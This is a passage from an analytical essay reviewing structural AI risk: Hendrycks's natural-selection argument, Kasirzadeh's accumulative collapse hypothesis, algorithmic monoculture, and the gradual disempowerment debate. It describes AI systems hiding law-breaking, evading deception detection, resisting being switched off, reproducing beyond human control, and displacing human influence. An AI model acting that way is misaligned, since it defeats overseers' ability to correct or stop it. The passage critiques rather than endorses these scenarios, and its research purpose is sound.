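| 4. Wilful indifference | Creators who expected harm but did not aim at it | A company keeps profitable software that creates problems for its users |
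| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intend harm | Someone loads a delivery drone with explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | States that intend harm | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Types 2 and 3 resemble what others call accidents, and types 5 and 6 resemble misuse. Type 4 covers people who knowingly risk harm to others for their own benefit, the group Krueger had in mind when he objected to dividing harms into accidents and misuse.

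Critch and Russell's real example of Type 1 is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes. They also tell a smaller, hypothetical story in which scientists release a free program that predicts people's behaviour from public information. Employers use it to reject applicants who it predicts are likely to be arrested within a year. Some of them can't find work and begin to steal. The police use the same program to choose suspects, and each arrest raises the risk it predicts for that person. The employers, the police and the scientists all contribute to a cycle that none of them planned.

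This story shows that responsibility can spread after one team has built a system. The tree is less good at showing how much structure contributes to the other types. If a company knowingly sells harmful software because its rivals would otherwise overtake it, the harm belongs to Type 4, even though the same pressure might have led any company to do the same. Clarke and Whittlestone found this difficulty with treating structural risk as a separate category. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the tree also does not distinguish catastrophes by how many people help to cause them, or by whether anyone does.

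For Type 1, Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms in the way governments regulate food. Lead in amounts too small for diners to notice can slowly damage their minds, so governments test food and require shops to keep records. Critch and Russell also want reports from companies that use very large amounts of computing power, and at least one institution to monitor how AI systems interact worldwide and check that people could still shut down or redirect an automated economy. They recognise that unless many countries adopt such rules, harmful algorithms may just move to countries without them. Regulators fail for this reason in the third version of the production web.

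### Natural selection among AI systems

The control loop in Critch's stories removes slow companies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will also select among AI systems, and that the winners will tend to be bad for people. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection and expects AI systems to meet all of them.

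1. **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. Armies, companies and private users will want different systems, and Hendrycks adds that a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than one alone.
2. **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, and AI systems may imitate their predecessors. They don't need to reproduce as animals do.
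3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Companies copy and improve products that sell, and drop those that don't.

None of this depends on biology, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Chrome spread because people liked it, while Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable and lost its users. Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

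Suppose selection favors a type of AI system that has 1% of the market, so that it grows 10% faster per period than the rest. The ratio of its share to the other systems' share starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each period. The type reaches half the market when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which takes about 48 periods, and 99% of the market after about 48 more. With an advantage of 0.1%, it would need about 4,600 periods to reach half. Hendrycks expects the periods to be short, because AI systems could go through many generations in one human generation.

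The three conditions do not specify which traits will spread. Hendrycks points out that they also hold for languages, musical genres and car designs, which have not displaced us. AI systems differ because they can act for themselves and may eventually do without people. He argues that being useful will help a system spread, but so will merely appearing useful or being hard to switch off. A system instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better.

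Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system's information spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in the same sense. He also considers why animals often cooperate, and doubts that the same reasons would protect us. Animals return favours, but very capable AI systems would gain little from any favours we could do them. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. Finally, groups that cooperate can defeat groups that don't, but a group of AI systems might do better without people in it.

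This account combines structure and agency. Competition selects the systems regardless of who runs the companies, but much of the final danger comes from the systems' own behaviour. Hendrycks also reaches the conclusion that Thorstad disputes by a different argument, which requires only that the systems people copy tend to have harmful traits, not that most possible goals favour power. He even expects competition to remove a paperclip maximiser, because pursuing a single goal so obsessively would put it at a disadvantage among other AI systems.

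*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Hendrycks reaches an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although biology and economics offer many. The calculation above shows why a model would help. It assumes that the harmful type has a 10% advantage, but Hendrycks has to establish that harmful traits would give AI systems any such advantage. His examples make one plausible in some situations but do not show how large it would be after accounting for fines, lost customers and the possibility of being switched off.

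### Breeders and wild populations

Critics of Hendrycks reply that developers choose which systems survive, and have good reason not to choose dangerous ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but call these a minimal test. They follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, small variations arise without a plan, and each individual inherits its traits from a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from one another, replace whole designs at once and can partly predict what a change will do.

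Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which ruthless competition can still produce gentle creatures if people select for gentleness. In a talk called *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues that people's choices are much less free than they look, because a developer who wants to stay in business has to select whatever is competitive. If one developer breeds out a selfish trait and its system performs worse, another will sell a system that still has the trait. Developers may also fail to detect deception, and once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development can be described as natural selection.

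That last step proves too little, because if every choice under competition counts as natural selection, then so does breeding friendly dogs for sale, and the label no longer gives us a reason to expect selfishness. His other points are better. Few owners would keep a dog that bit them, but people have bred guard dogs to bite strangers. Customers' choices protect people from traits that the customers can see and would suffer from. They protect people less when a system only appears useful, or when the harm falls on someone else, as with the waste from the fish farms.

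Both sides see a danger in AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich think superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" in this way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They believe AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Such systems would not have to be more intelligent than people to be hard to control. As Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

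Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close we are to such a scenario. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that when a threat is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. The principle supports preparing early, but we can't use it to judge how near the danger is.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) shows that a language model can reproduce itself with variation that its descendants inherit, which gives natural selection something to act on. But a lineage that comes to copy itself perfectly stops evolving, because no variation remains. The models also rely on their environment to run, train and sample them, much as a virus relies on the cell it infects.

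Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities. For models like these, the assessment would have to establish who provides the computers they reproduce on and whether that person could still switch them off.

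## Small harms that add up to collapse, 2022 to 2025

Critch and Hendrycks both trace disaster to competition, which keeps pushing companies and AI systems in the same direction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh considers many different harms from AI, none of which could destroy a civilisation alone. She argues that together they could weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. Others had begun to think along these lines, including Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who wrote in 2022 about existing AI as a potential "existential risk factor", but Kasirzadeh developed the idea into a hypothesis with a mechanism.

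### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh opposes a view she attributes to Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk. Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive event, and an existential catastrophe has to be the moment in history when humanity failed. A series of events that only together add up to something terrible would not count.

Kasirzadeh calls one view the decisive hypothesis: that existential risks from superintelligent AI are possible abrupt, large-scale events that would make humanity extinct or cause "an unrecoverable decline in its potential". Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maker. Her own accumulative hypothesis is that existential risks from AI result from a series of smaller disruptions that build up over time, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here means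 the ability to absorb a shock and recover.

The paperclip maker could destroy even a healthy society, while an accumulative catastrophe ends with an event that society would have survived if earlier damage had not weakened it. Either catastrophe can end suddenly, so speed alone does not distinguish them. The accumulative hypothesis also requires a collapse, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence while the economy and the state keep running.

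The distinction is relevant to a dispute among AI researchers. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, because hers were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, fake news, surveillance and job losses can be part of an existential risk.

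### How a disturbance spreads

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a whole affect one another, to follow a disturbance through four steps.

1. A perturbation starts the process. A bug makes a popular AI model underestimate tomorrow's demand for electricity.
2. The disturbance spreads through a network. Power companies, traders and factories all use the model's forecast.
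3. The effects grow. Power companies schedule too few generators. Trading programs treat the low price as further evidence of low demand and push it lower, and factories plan extra shifts to use the cheap power.
4. The system crosses a threshold, which is called a critical transition. Demand exceeds supply the next evening, one power station overloads and shuts down, its load shifts to the others, and the whole region goes dark.

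Step 3 contains both kinds of growth that Kasirzadeh describes. In an error cascade, one system builds on another's mistake. In a feedback loop, a disturbance returns to where it started and grows each time.

The blackout resembles a system accident, but Kasirzadeh applies the same steps to whole societies and to damage that builds up over years. She focuses on economic, political and military systems. A superintelligence would be connected to all of them, and nothing would limit it the way a shortage of prey limits predators. In the accumulative case, each AI system disturbs only part of society, but the damage spreads and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

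### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants keep people company and help them make decisions, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Propaganda adapts to each person's responses, and every success makes the next attempt easier. Criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities and later to build networks that can attack power grids. Laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier germs. Governments increase surveillance, and when citizens resist, they increase it further. People who think they may be watched stop saying what they believe.

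Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

Kasirzadeh describes these harms largely one at a time, but they could plausibly make one another worse. Unemployed people have grievances that propagandists can exploit. Cyberattacks give governments a reason for more surveillance, which silences the critics who might have exposed its abuses. When voters can't tell real evidence from fake, they find it harder to agree on a remedy for any of these harms.

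Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. Small errors in AI systems become serious under the new conditions, and hospitals and communications fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

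The trigger is the weakest part of the story. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but an attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Someone also planned the attack, so an agent-based account explains the trigger, and only the failure to recover is structural. A storm or bank failure of the kind that countries regularly survive would have tested the idea better.

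### A threshold in one equation

It may seem odd that small harms could cause a sudden collapse when the ones before them did little. Kasirzadeh mentions the mathematics of such jumps in a footnote but does not use it. A standard equation, which is not from her paper, shows how they can happen:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let *x* measure how disrupted a society is, and let *r* measure the pressure on it. The left side is how fast *x* changes, so the society is at rest when the right side is zero. With no pressure (*r* = 0), it can rest at *x* = −1, where it works well, or at *x* = 1, where it has collapsed. It can also balance at *x* = 0, but any small push sends it towards one of the other two values.

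Suppose the society starts at −1 and each new harm raises *r* by 0.05, with enough time between harms for it to settle.

| Harms so far | *r* | Where *x* settles | Sudden shock needed to cause collapse | Speed of recovery from a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1.16 | (already collapsed) | |

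Seven harms move *x* only from −1 to about −0.71. The eighth is no larger than the others, but it takes *r* past a threshold of about 0.385, where the healthy resting point disappears, and *x* jumps to about 1.16. Undoing the eighth harm lowers *x* only to about 1.14. Undoing all eight lowers it to 1, and the society is still collapsed. It returns to its healthy state only after sixteen steps in reverse, when *r* has fallen to −0.40.

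The fourth column comes closest to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. After seven harms the society still looks fairly healthy, but it would now collapse under a shock less than a third the size of what it could once withstand.

None of this shows that real societies have such a threshold. In the simpler equation dx/dt = r − x, every harm moves the system by the same 0.05, and undoing the harm brings it back. The accumulative hypothesis depends on societies behaving more like the first equation, which would need evidence.

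### Where the pressure comes from

The equation adds all harms together, whatever caused them. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts structural risks by cause. Kilian starts with two groups, which he credits to Clarke, and adds a third for feedback loops.

- **Antecedent structural causes** are norms and incentives that were there before the AI system. Software developers have a strong tradition of publishing their work freely. If a company does this with a powerful AI model and someone later finds a dangerous ability in it, the company can't recall the copies.
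- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology, which then changes society. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which many believe have moved users towards more extreme and more predictable preferences.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** run in both directions. China's programme for sharing civilian research with its army increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. According to Kilian, this created a black market in chips and sped up China's own chipmaking, which gives both governments more reason to race.

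Kilian admits that deciding which cause comes first is a chicken-and-egg problem. An American official might trace the chip dispute to China's army, while a Chinese official might trace it to the American restrictions. The categories are therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for counting risks.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies emergent risks, which come from the interaction of several AI systems and which nobody could deduce from any one of them. In its scenario of an electricity network run by AI, trading programs may all copy one another's trades, or keep prices high without any agreement to do so. In its social welfare scenario, interacting agents end up scoring people implicitly. The paper distinguishes sudden harms, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, such as growing political polarisation. Its scenarios describe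 what could go wrong but do not estimate how often it would.

### When everyone relies on the same model

AI systems can fail together without communicating. Suppose ten employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program and it gives the same result for an applicant each time, the chance is one in ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared program, a good applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all ten.

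Researchers call this reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can leave society worse off even when it seems best to each user. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues introduced a way to measure how far systems with shared components exclude the same people.

Buying AI models from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than we might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Programmers face the same problem when they use one model to check another. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much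 as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more models does not remove shared errors. If *N* models each make errors with variance σ² (a measure of their spread), and the average correlation between the errors of two models is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

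The first term shrinks as *N* grows because independent errors cancel out. The second term does not depend on *N*, so adding models does not reduce it. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and measured the part of each trading decision not explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The variance of this part was 0.021 for one model, of which about 0.010 never cancels. For eight such models, the formula gives a variance of about 0.011, compared with under 0.003 if their errors were independent.

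The correlation was higher between more capable models, but models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than models from different companies. These results are tentative because they come from only seven models. A higher correlation also does not always mean more danger, because a better model may make smaller errors, which lowers σ².

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one asset. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than traders who bought and sold at random did. But when every model received comments in each round claiming that the true value was 25–30% lower than it appeared, pricing errors in a market made up only of language models were five to seven times as large as those in a market of random traders.

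This shows how agreement can change from a strength into a weakness. But the comparison favors the random traders, who can't be misled because they don't read the news. Human investors who all believed the same false story might have done just as badly. The comments also included advice to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow bad advice. Shared information caused most of the harm here, and a mix of different models given the same comments could have failed in the same way.

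Canadian regulators nevertheless warned in their annual report for 2025 that heavy reliance on a few AI models could make markets more volatile and harder to trade in, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*. An expert quoted in *Expert Assessment* (2025) similarly worries that relying too much on any one technique makes farming less resilient. A farmer with several crops and tools can fall back on the others if one fails.

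Shared models make the accumulative hypothesis more plausible because they can turn a small fault into a large one. When many banks use the same model, a mistake that would once have affected one of them can affect them all at once, leaving none able to help the others.

### How much damage is too much

Kasirzadeh does not say where the threshold lies, though in a footnote she suggests looking for it through risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because if society survives ten more years of harm from AI, a supporter can still say that collapse is closer.

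She also considers the related objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that this complexity is an advantage because it makes the model more realistic, but that doesn't make the model easier to test. She sensibly proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, and that researchers simulate how the damage builds up.

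We may not need to know the threshold. In the table above, the society takes about four times as long to recover from a small shock after seven harms as it does at the start. Researchers could therefore check whether power grids, markets and public trust take longer to recover from similar shocks as people rely more on AI. If they recovered just as quickly after years of heavy AI use, the hypothesis would lose support. The test is imperfect, because recovery can slow for other reasons and a sudden large shock would give no warning.

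*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual harms are harder to recognise and attribute, but that this does not make them less significant. Their significance can't be judged from this difficulty, which is a further reason to measure them.

### Societies that fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in it hardly ever notice a problem and fix it. As counterexamples, he cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects responses to differ between countries. The European Union, for example, may be better placed to absorb job losses because of its tradition of social protection. A widely believed prediction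 of disaster might also prevent it by making people act.

Jedlička slightly overstates the case, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would become too weak to contain the damage. But he is right about the scenario, where the main example of resistance, against surveillance, only leads to more surveillance. His own examples also show how uncertain resistance is. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that conflict over AI could turn violent, which would add to the pressure on a fragile society. He also concedes that escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee escaping this one.

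Societies can also recover after a collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from most of the pandemic's disruption. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) adopt her distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, but regard a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as extremely unlikely.

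Kasirzadeh's best reply would be that earlier societies often recovered with help from neighbours who had escaped the disaster, and a global collapse would leave no such neighbours. The equation supports the weaker conclusion that a collapsed society can recover, but only if people remove much more pressure than they added. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk. The evidence fits that version better, and a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worth preventing even if the survivors rebuilt.

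### Whether it would be an AI risk

A collapse with many causes can still count as an AI risk, even though cyberattacks, propaganda and unemployment all existed before modern AI. Suppose that five of the eight harms in the table come from AI and three come from elsewhere. *r* would have stopped at 0.15 without AI and at 0.25 without the other causes, both below the threshold for collapse. The collapse is therefore equally a risk from AI and from the other causes, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

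It would also be a structural risk under Shah and colleagues' definition. Removing a single harm would keep *r* at 0.35 only until the next one occurred.

The label matters less than whether reducing the harm from AI would help, and in this example it would. Reducing one of the other causes might still be cheaper. A government that feared the blackouts of 2040 could regulate AI, or it could build power grids that keep working when a neighbouring grid fails.

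## Gradual disempowerment and the dispute over aligned AI, 2025 to 2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any person seizing it. The society could avoid the collapse Kasirzadeh describes and may even work better than before.

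Their argument has six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people today, in that they broadly produce what people want.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through explicit acts such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
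4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people will permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. That would be an existential catastrophe, and in the extreme case people could no longer keep themselves alive.

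The fourth claim resembles Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and Critch's production web is one way the third could come true in the economy. The second claim is the most distinctive. Kulveit centres his own short summary on it in a February 2025 blog post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He writes that, to the extent that civilisation serves people, it does so mostly because people are useful to it.

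### What people gain from being needed

Explicit control is easy to see, as when voters remove a government or customers stop buying from a company. Implicit alignment works without anyone demanding it, because those in power need other people's labor or cooperation. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still has to pay them enough to live on, and a government that wants coal has a reason to keep cholera out of the mining town. Similarly, a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it.

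The two kinds of influence support each other. Customers can only boycott a shop if they have money to spend elsewhere, and most people get that money from wages. A president who wants to cancel an election may hesitate because strikers could stop the trains. Automation can therefore weaken explicit control even if no laws change.

No large society has ever run without human workers, so nobody has seen what happens when implicit alignment disappears. The historical evidence is mixed. The Soviet Union needed educated workers and millions of soldiers, and it schooled and fed them without letting them choose their government. But retired people do very well in many democracies although employers no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and vote accordingly. Even so, these cases suggest that being needed guarantees less than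 the argument implies, and that people who aren't needed can sometimes protect themselves by other means.

### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at roughly 70% of the economy and labour's share of income at roughly 60%. Companies mostly make what people want because people do most of the buying, which they can afford because they earn wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and automated companies account for a larger share of spending. Producers then have more reason to supply data centres instead of household goods.

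In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, described how employers might come to see people as too unreliable to involve in fast automated production. Investors would stop paying for universities because machines offered a better return, leaving fewer people with the skills to take the work back. This process could also start before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose output reflects human values less well than purely human work does. Such teams may still win business if they are more efficient.

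So far, culture has depended on people to invent ideas, spread them and live by them, which limits how harmful an idea can become. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, dwindled to a handful of members once converts stopped coming. An idea that makes its believers idle or childless usually holds their group back in the same way. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an idea even if its believers fared badly. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a more familiar route, in which media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment and then find that the same techniques can sway elections.

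States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep their titles while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and interpret existing ones for them. Officials might begin to see human decisions as slow and a security risk. An automated security service could also put down a revolt that human soldiers might have joined. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the end of this process as a situation in which citizens can still vote, but systems that don't depend on them make the decisions.

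Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. He expects governments without that advantage to restrict freedom, whichever party wins. If 30% or 40% of adults had no job and could protest all day, he says, a state that allowed protest as freely as today's democracies do would collapse. Citizens would also have more reason to fear one another. If everyone lived on a fixed public budget, whatever one group won would come out of another's share, whereas a neighbour's success takes little from people who produce their own income. Duvenaud grants that this conflict is not quite inevitable, because people could press together for a bigger budget.

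A loss in one of these areas can weaken people in the others. Suppose a country automates road haulage. The drivers' union loses its members and can no longer put pressure on ministers by striking. The haulage companies now pay a larger share of the country's taxes, and they spend part of their profits lobbying for laws that let AI systems inspect the lorries as well. Young people who grew up without lorry drivers find this normal, so a later government finds little support for bringing back human inspectors. A government could interrupt the sequence at any stage by taxing the companies and retraining the drivers, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would become less willing and less able to do so as the sequence went on.

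### Richer and less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of resources and influence shrinks even though they may grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The figures below are invented, except for the starting value of 70%, which comes from the paper.

| | Today | After tenfold growth | After basic resources triple in price |
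|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that people direct | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| People's spending | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Basic resources this could buy | 70 | 140 | 47 |

In the second column, people have lost most of their influence over the economy but can buy twice as much as before, so few of them would complain. In the last column, they spend the same amount, but it buys only two-thirds as much land, food or energy as it does today. Nobody has taken anything from them, but buyers in the other 86% of the economy have outbid them.

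Duvenaud expects the danger to follow a period of prosperity, which might be long. People could enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows, until some basic resource ran short. He imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land, which others come to regard as criminally wasteful because the same energy could run millions of virtual beings. He puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. But he says he has no decisive story for why people couldn't keep a small income from the machine economy forever, so his estimate rests on much more than this argument.

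*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, the situation in the second column of the table is not yet a catastrophe, but would become one if people could no longer raise their 14% when they needed to.

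### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has also written about AI-enabled coups, argues that every convincing version of gradual disempowerment involves either misaligned AI or power concentration, where a few people capture most of the influence and the rest lose it. He accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which everybody loses influence even though the alignment problem has been solved, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

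His economic argument is that if human labour becomes worthless, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI systems invest for them as skilfully as anyone. If AI systems earned wages too, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. Since people would still have the money, they would also decide what culture was worth producing.

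Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people. If the systems were aligned and far more competent than humans, insisting that humans decide might be like letting a ten-year-old decide. An AI takeover or a coup might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it, but gradual disempowerment would be visible as it happened. People could respond later, when they understood it better and had AI to help them.

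Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well, he thinks disempowerment could still happen without power concentrating in a few hands. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the argument depends on misalignment. Critch and Christiano had the same difficulty with the word when they argued about the production web. But Kulveit and Davidson disagree about more than the definition, since Davidson said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking even on the weaker one.

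### Living on property

Kulveit doubts that owning capital would protect people for long. Property rights, taxes and benefits all depend on state enforcement, even in the United States and Britain, where property rights seem secure. If people lived entirely on property and benefits, they would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

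Duvenaud also noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advisers were. Another commenter replied that the law barred AI systems at least as firmly, so the restriction gave AI systems no advantage over people. Davidson concluded that such rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

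That conclusion is consistent with two economics papers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that everyone has a brain, but few people own much capital and even fewer own AI services. Full automation would therefore increase inequality by default. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation can raise total consumption while reducing consumption by low-skilled households with little wealth. A tax high enough to eliminate automation would support the wages at risk, but in one version of the model it would also cut total consumption by about 15%. Poor households do better if they own part of the capital or receive transfers.

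*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, treats gradual disempowerment as an ordinary problem of taxation. It argues that someone will receive the returns from automation, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still have the power to vote and regulate. This is a fair answer to the fear that there won't be enough money. But it doesn't answer Kulveit's point that votes may count for less once the state stops needing voters, because it assumes that the government will still be responsive.

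Davidson explains well why wealth would not automatically pass to machines, and his opponents why most people would have little security once all they had was a claim that depended on someone else honouring it. Together, these arguments make power concentration look more likely than everyone losing influence.

### Kings, landowners and ministries

Kulveit argues that the elite could lose power too, and uses the British monarchy to show that formal power can outlast real power by centuries. Kings once decided what customs duties to collect and spent the money. Today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has practically no say in it.

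A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. The AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the others, which is the scenario that gradual disempowerment was meant to replace.

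The same commenter conceded that persuasion had played a part, since the French court read Voltaire, who was wittier than the aristocracy's defenders. But the commenter thought AI could make wit plentiful. If supporters of human control paid for just 1% of what AI systems wrote, that 1% might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and readers could choose the side they preferred. Another commenter thought kings had become dispensable because they no longer had a job to do. In the Middle Ages they settled disputes between powerful lords, but they lost that justification as they gathered real power for themselves.

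Duvenaud's comparison with English landowners involves no bloodshed. Before the Industrial Revolution the aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs personally, but it missed most of the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer. People can therefore own nearly everything at the start of a transformation and still lose their position peacefully. Because other people owned the mills, though, the case doesn't show that owners would lose their position to machines. Davidson's investors would also be better placed than aristocrats who kept their money in farmland, since their AI advisers would tell them to invest in the new industries.

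Kulveit's argument about present-day institutions relies less on history. He expects the AI systems in a government department to serve the department rather than its current minister. He argues that if the US government's systems served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. If the systems served the government as a whole, no individual would have much power over them, and people would end up approving whatever they proposed. He thinks the head of a large organisation often already serves it more than controls it.

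Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why systems that really served the state wouldn't pursue its stated aims, such as protecting its people. A minister might, for example, want to stop a cut to disability benefits. Her department's AI system tells her, truthfully, that this would break the spending rules. She can ask the cabinet to change the rules, but each of her colleagues has a system that explains, also truthfully, what the change would cost his own department. She loses, though nobody has deceived or overruled her. But ministers already lose such arguments today, and sometimes win them, so Kulveit needs a further reason why they would stop winning. His best one is that nobody outside the cabinet could put pressure on it any longer.

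### Who forms the customer's wants

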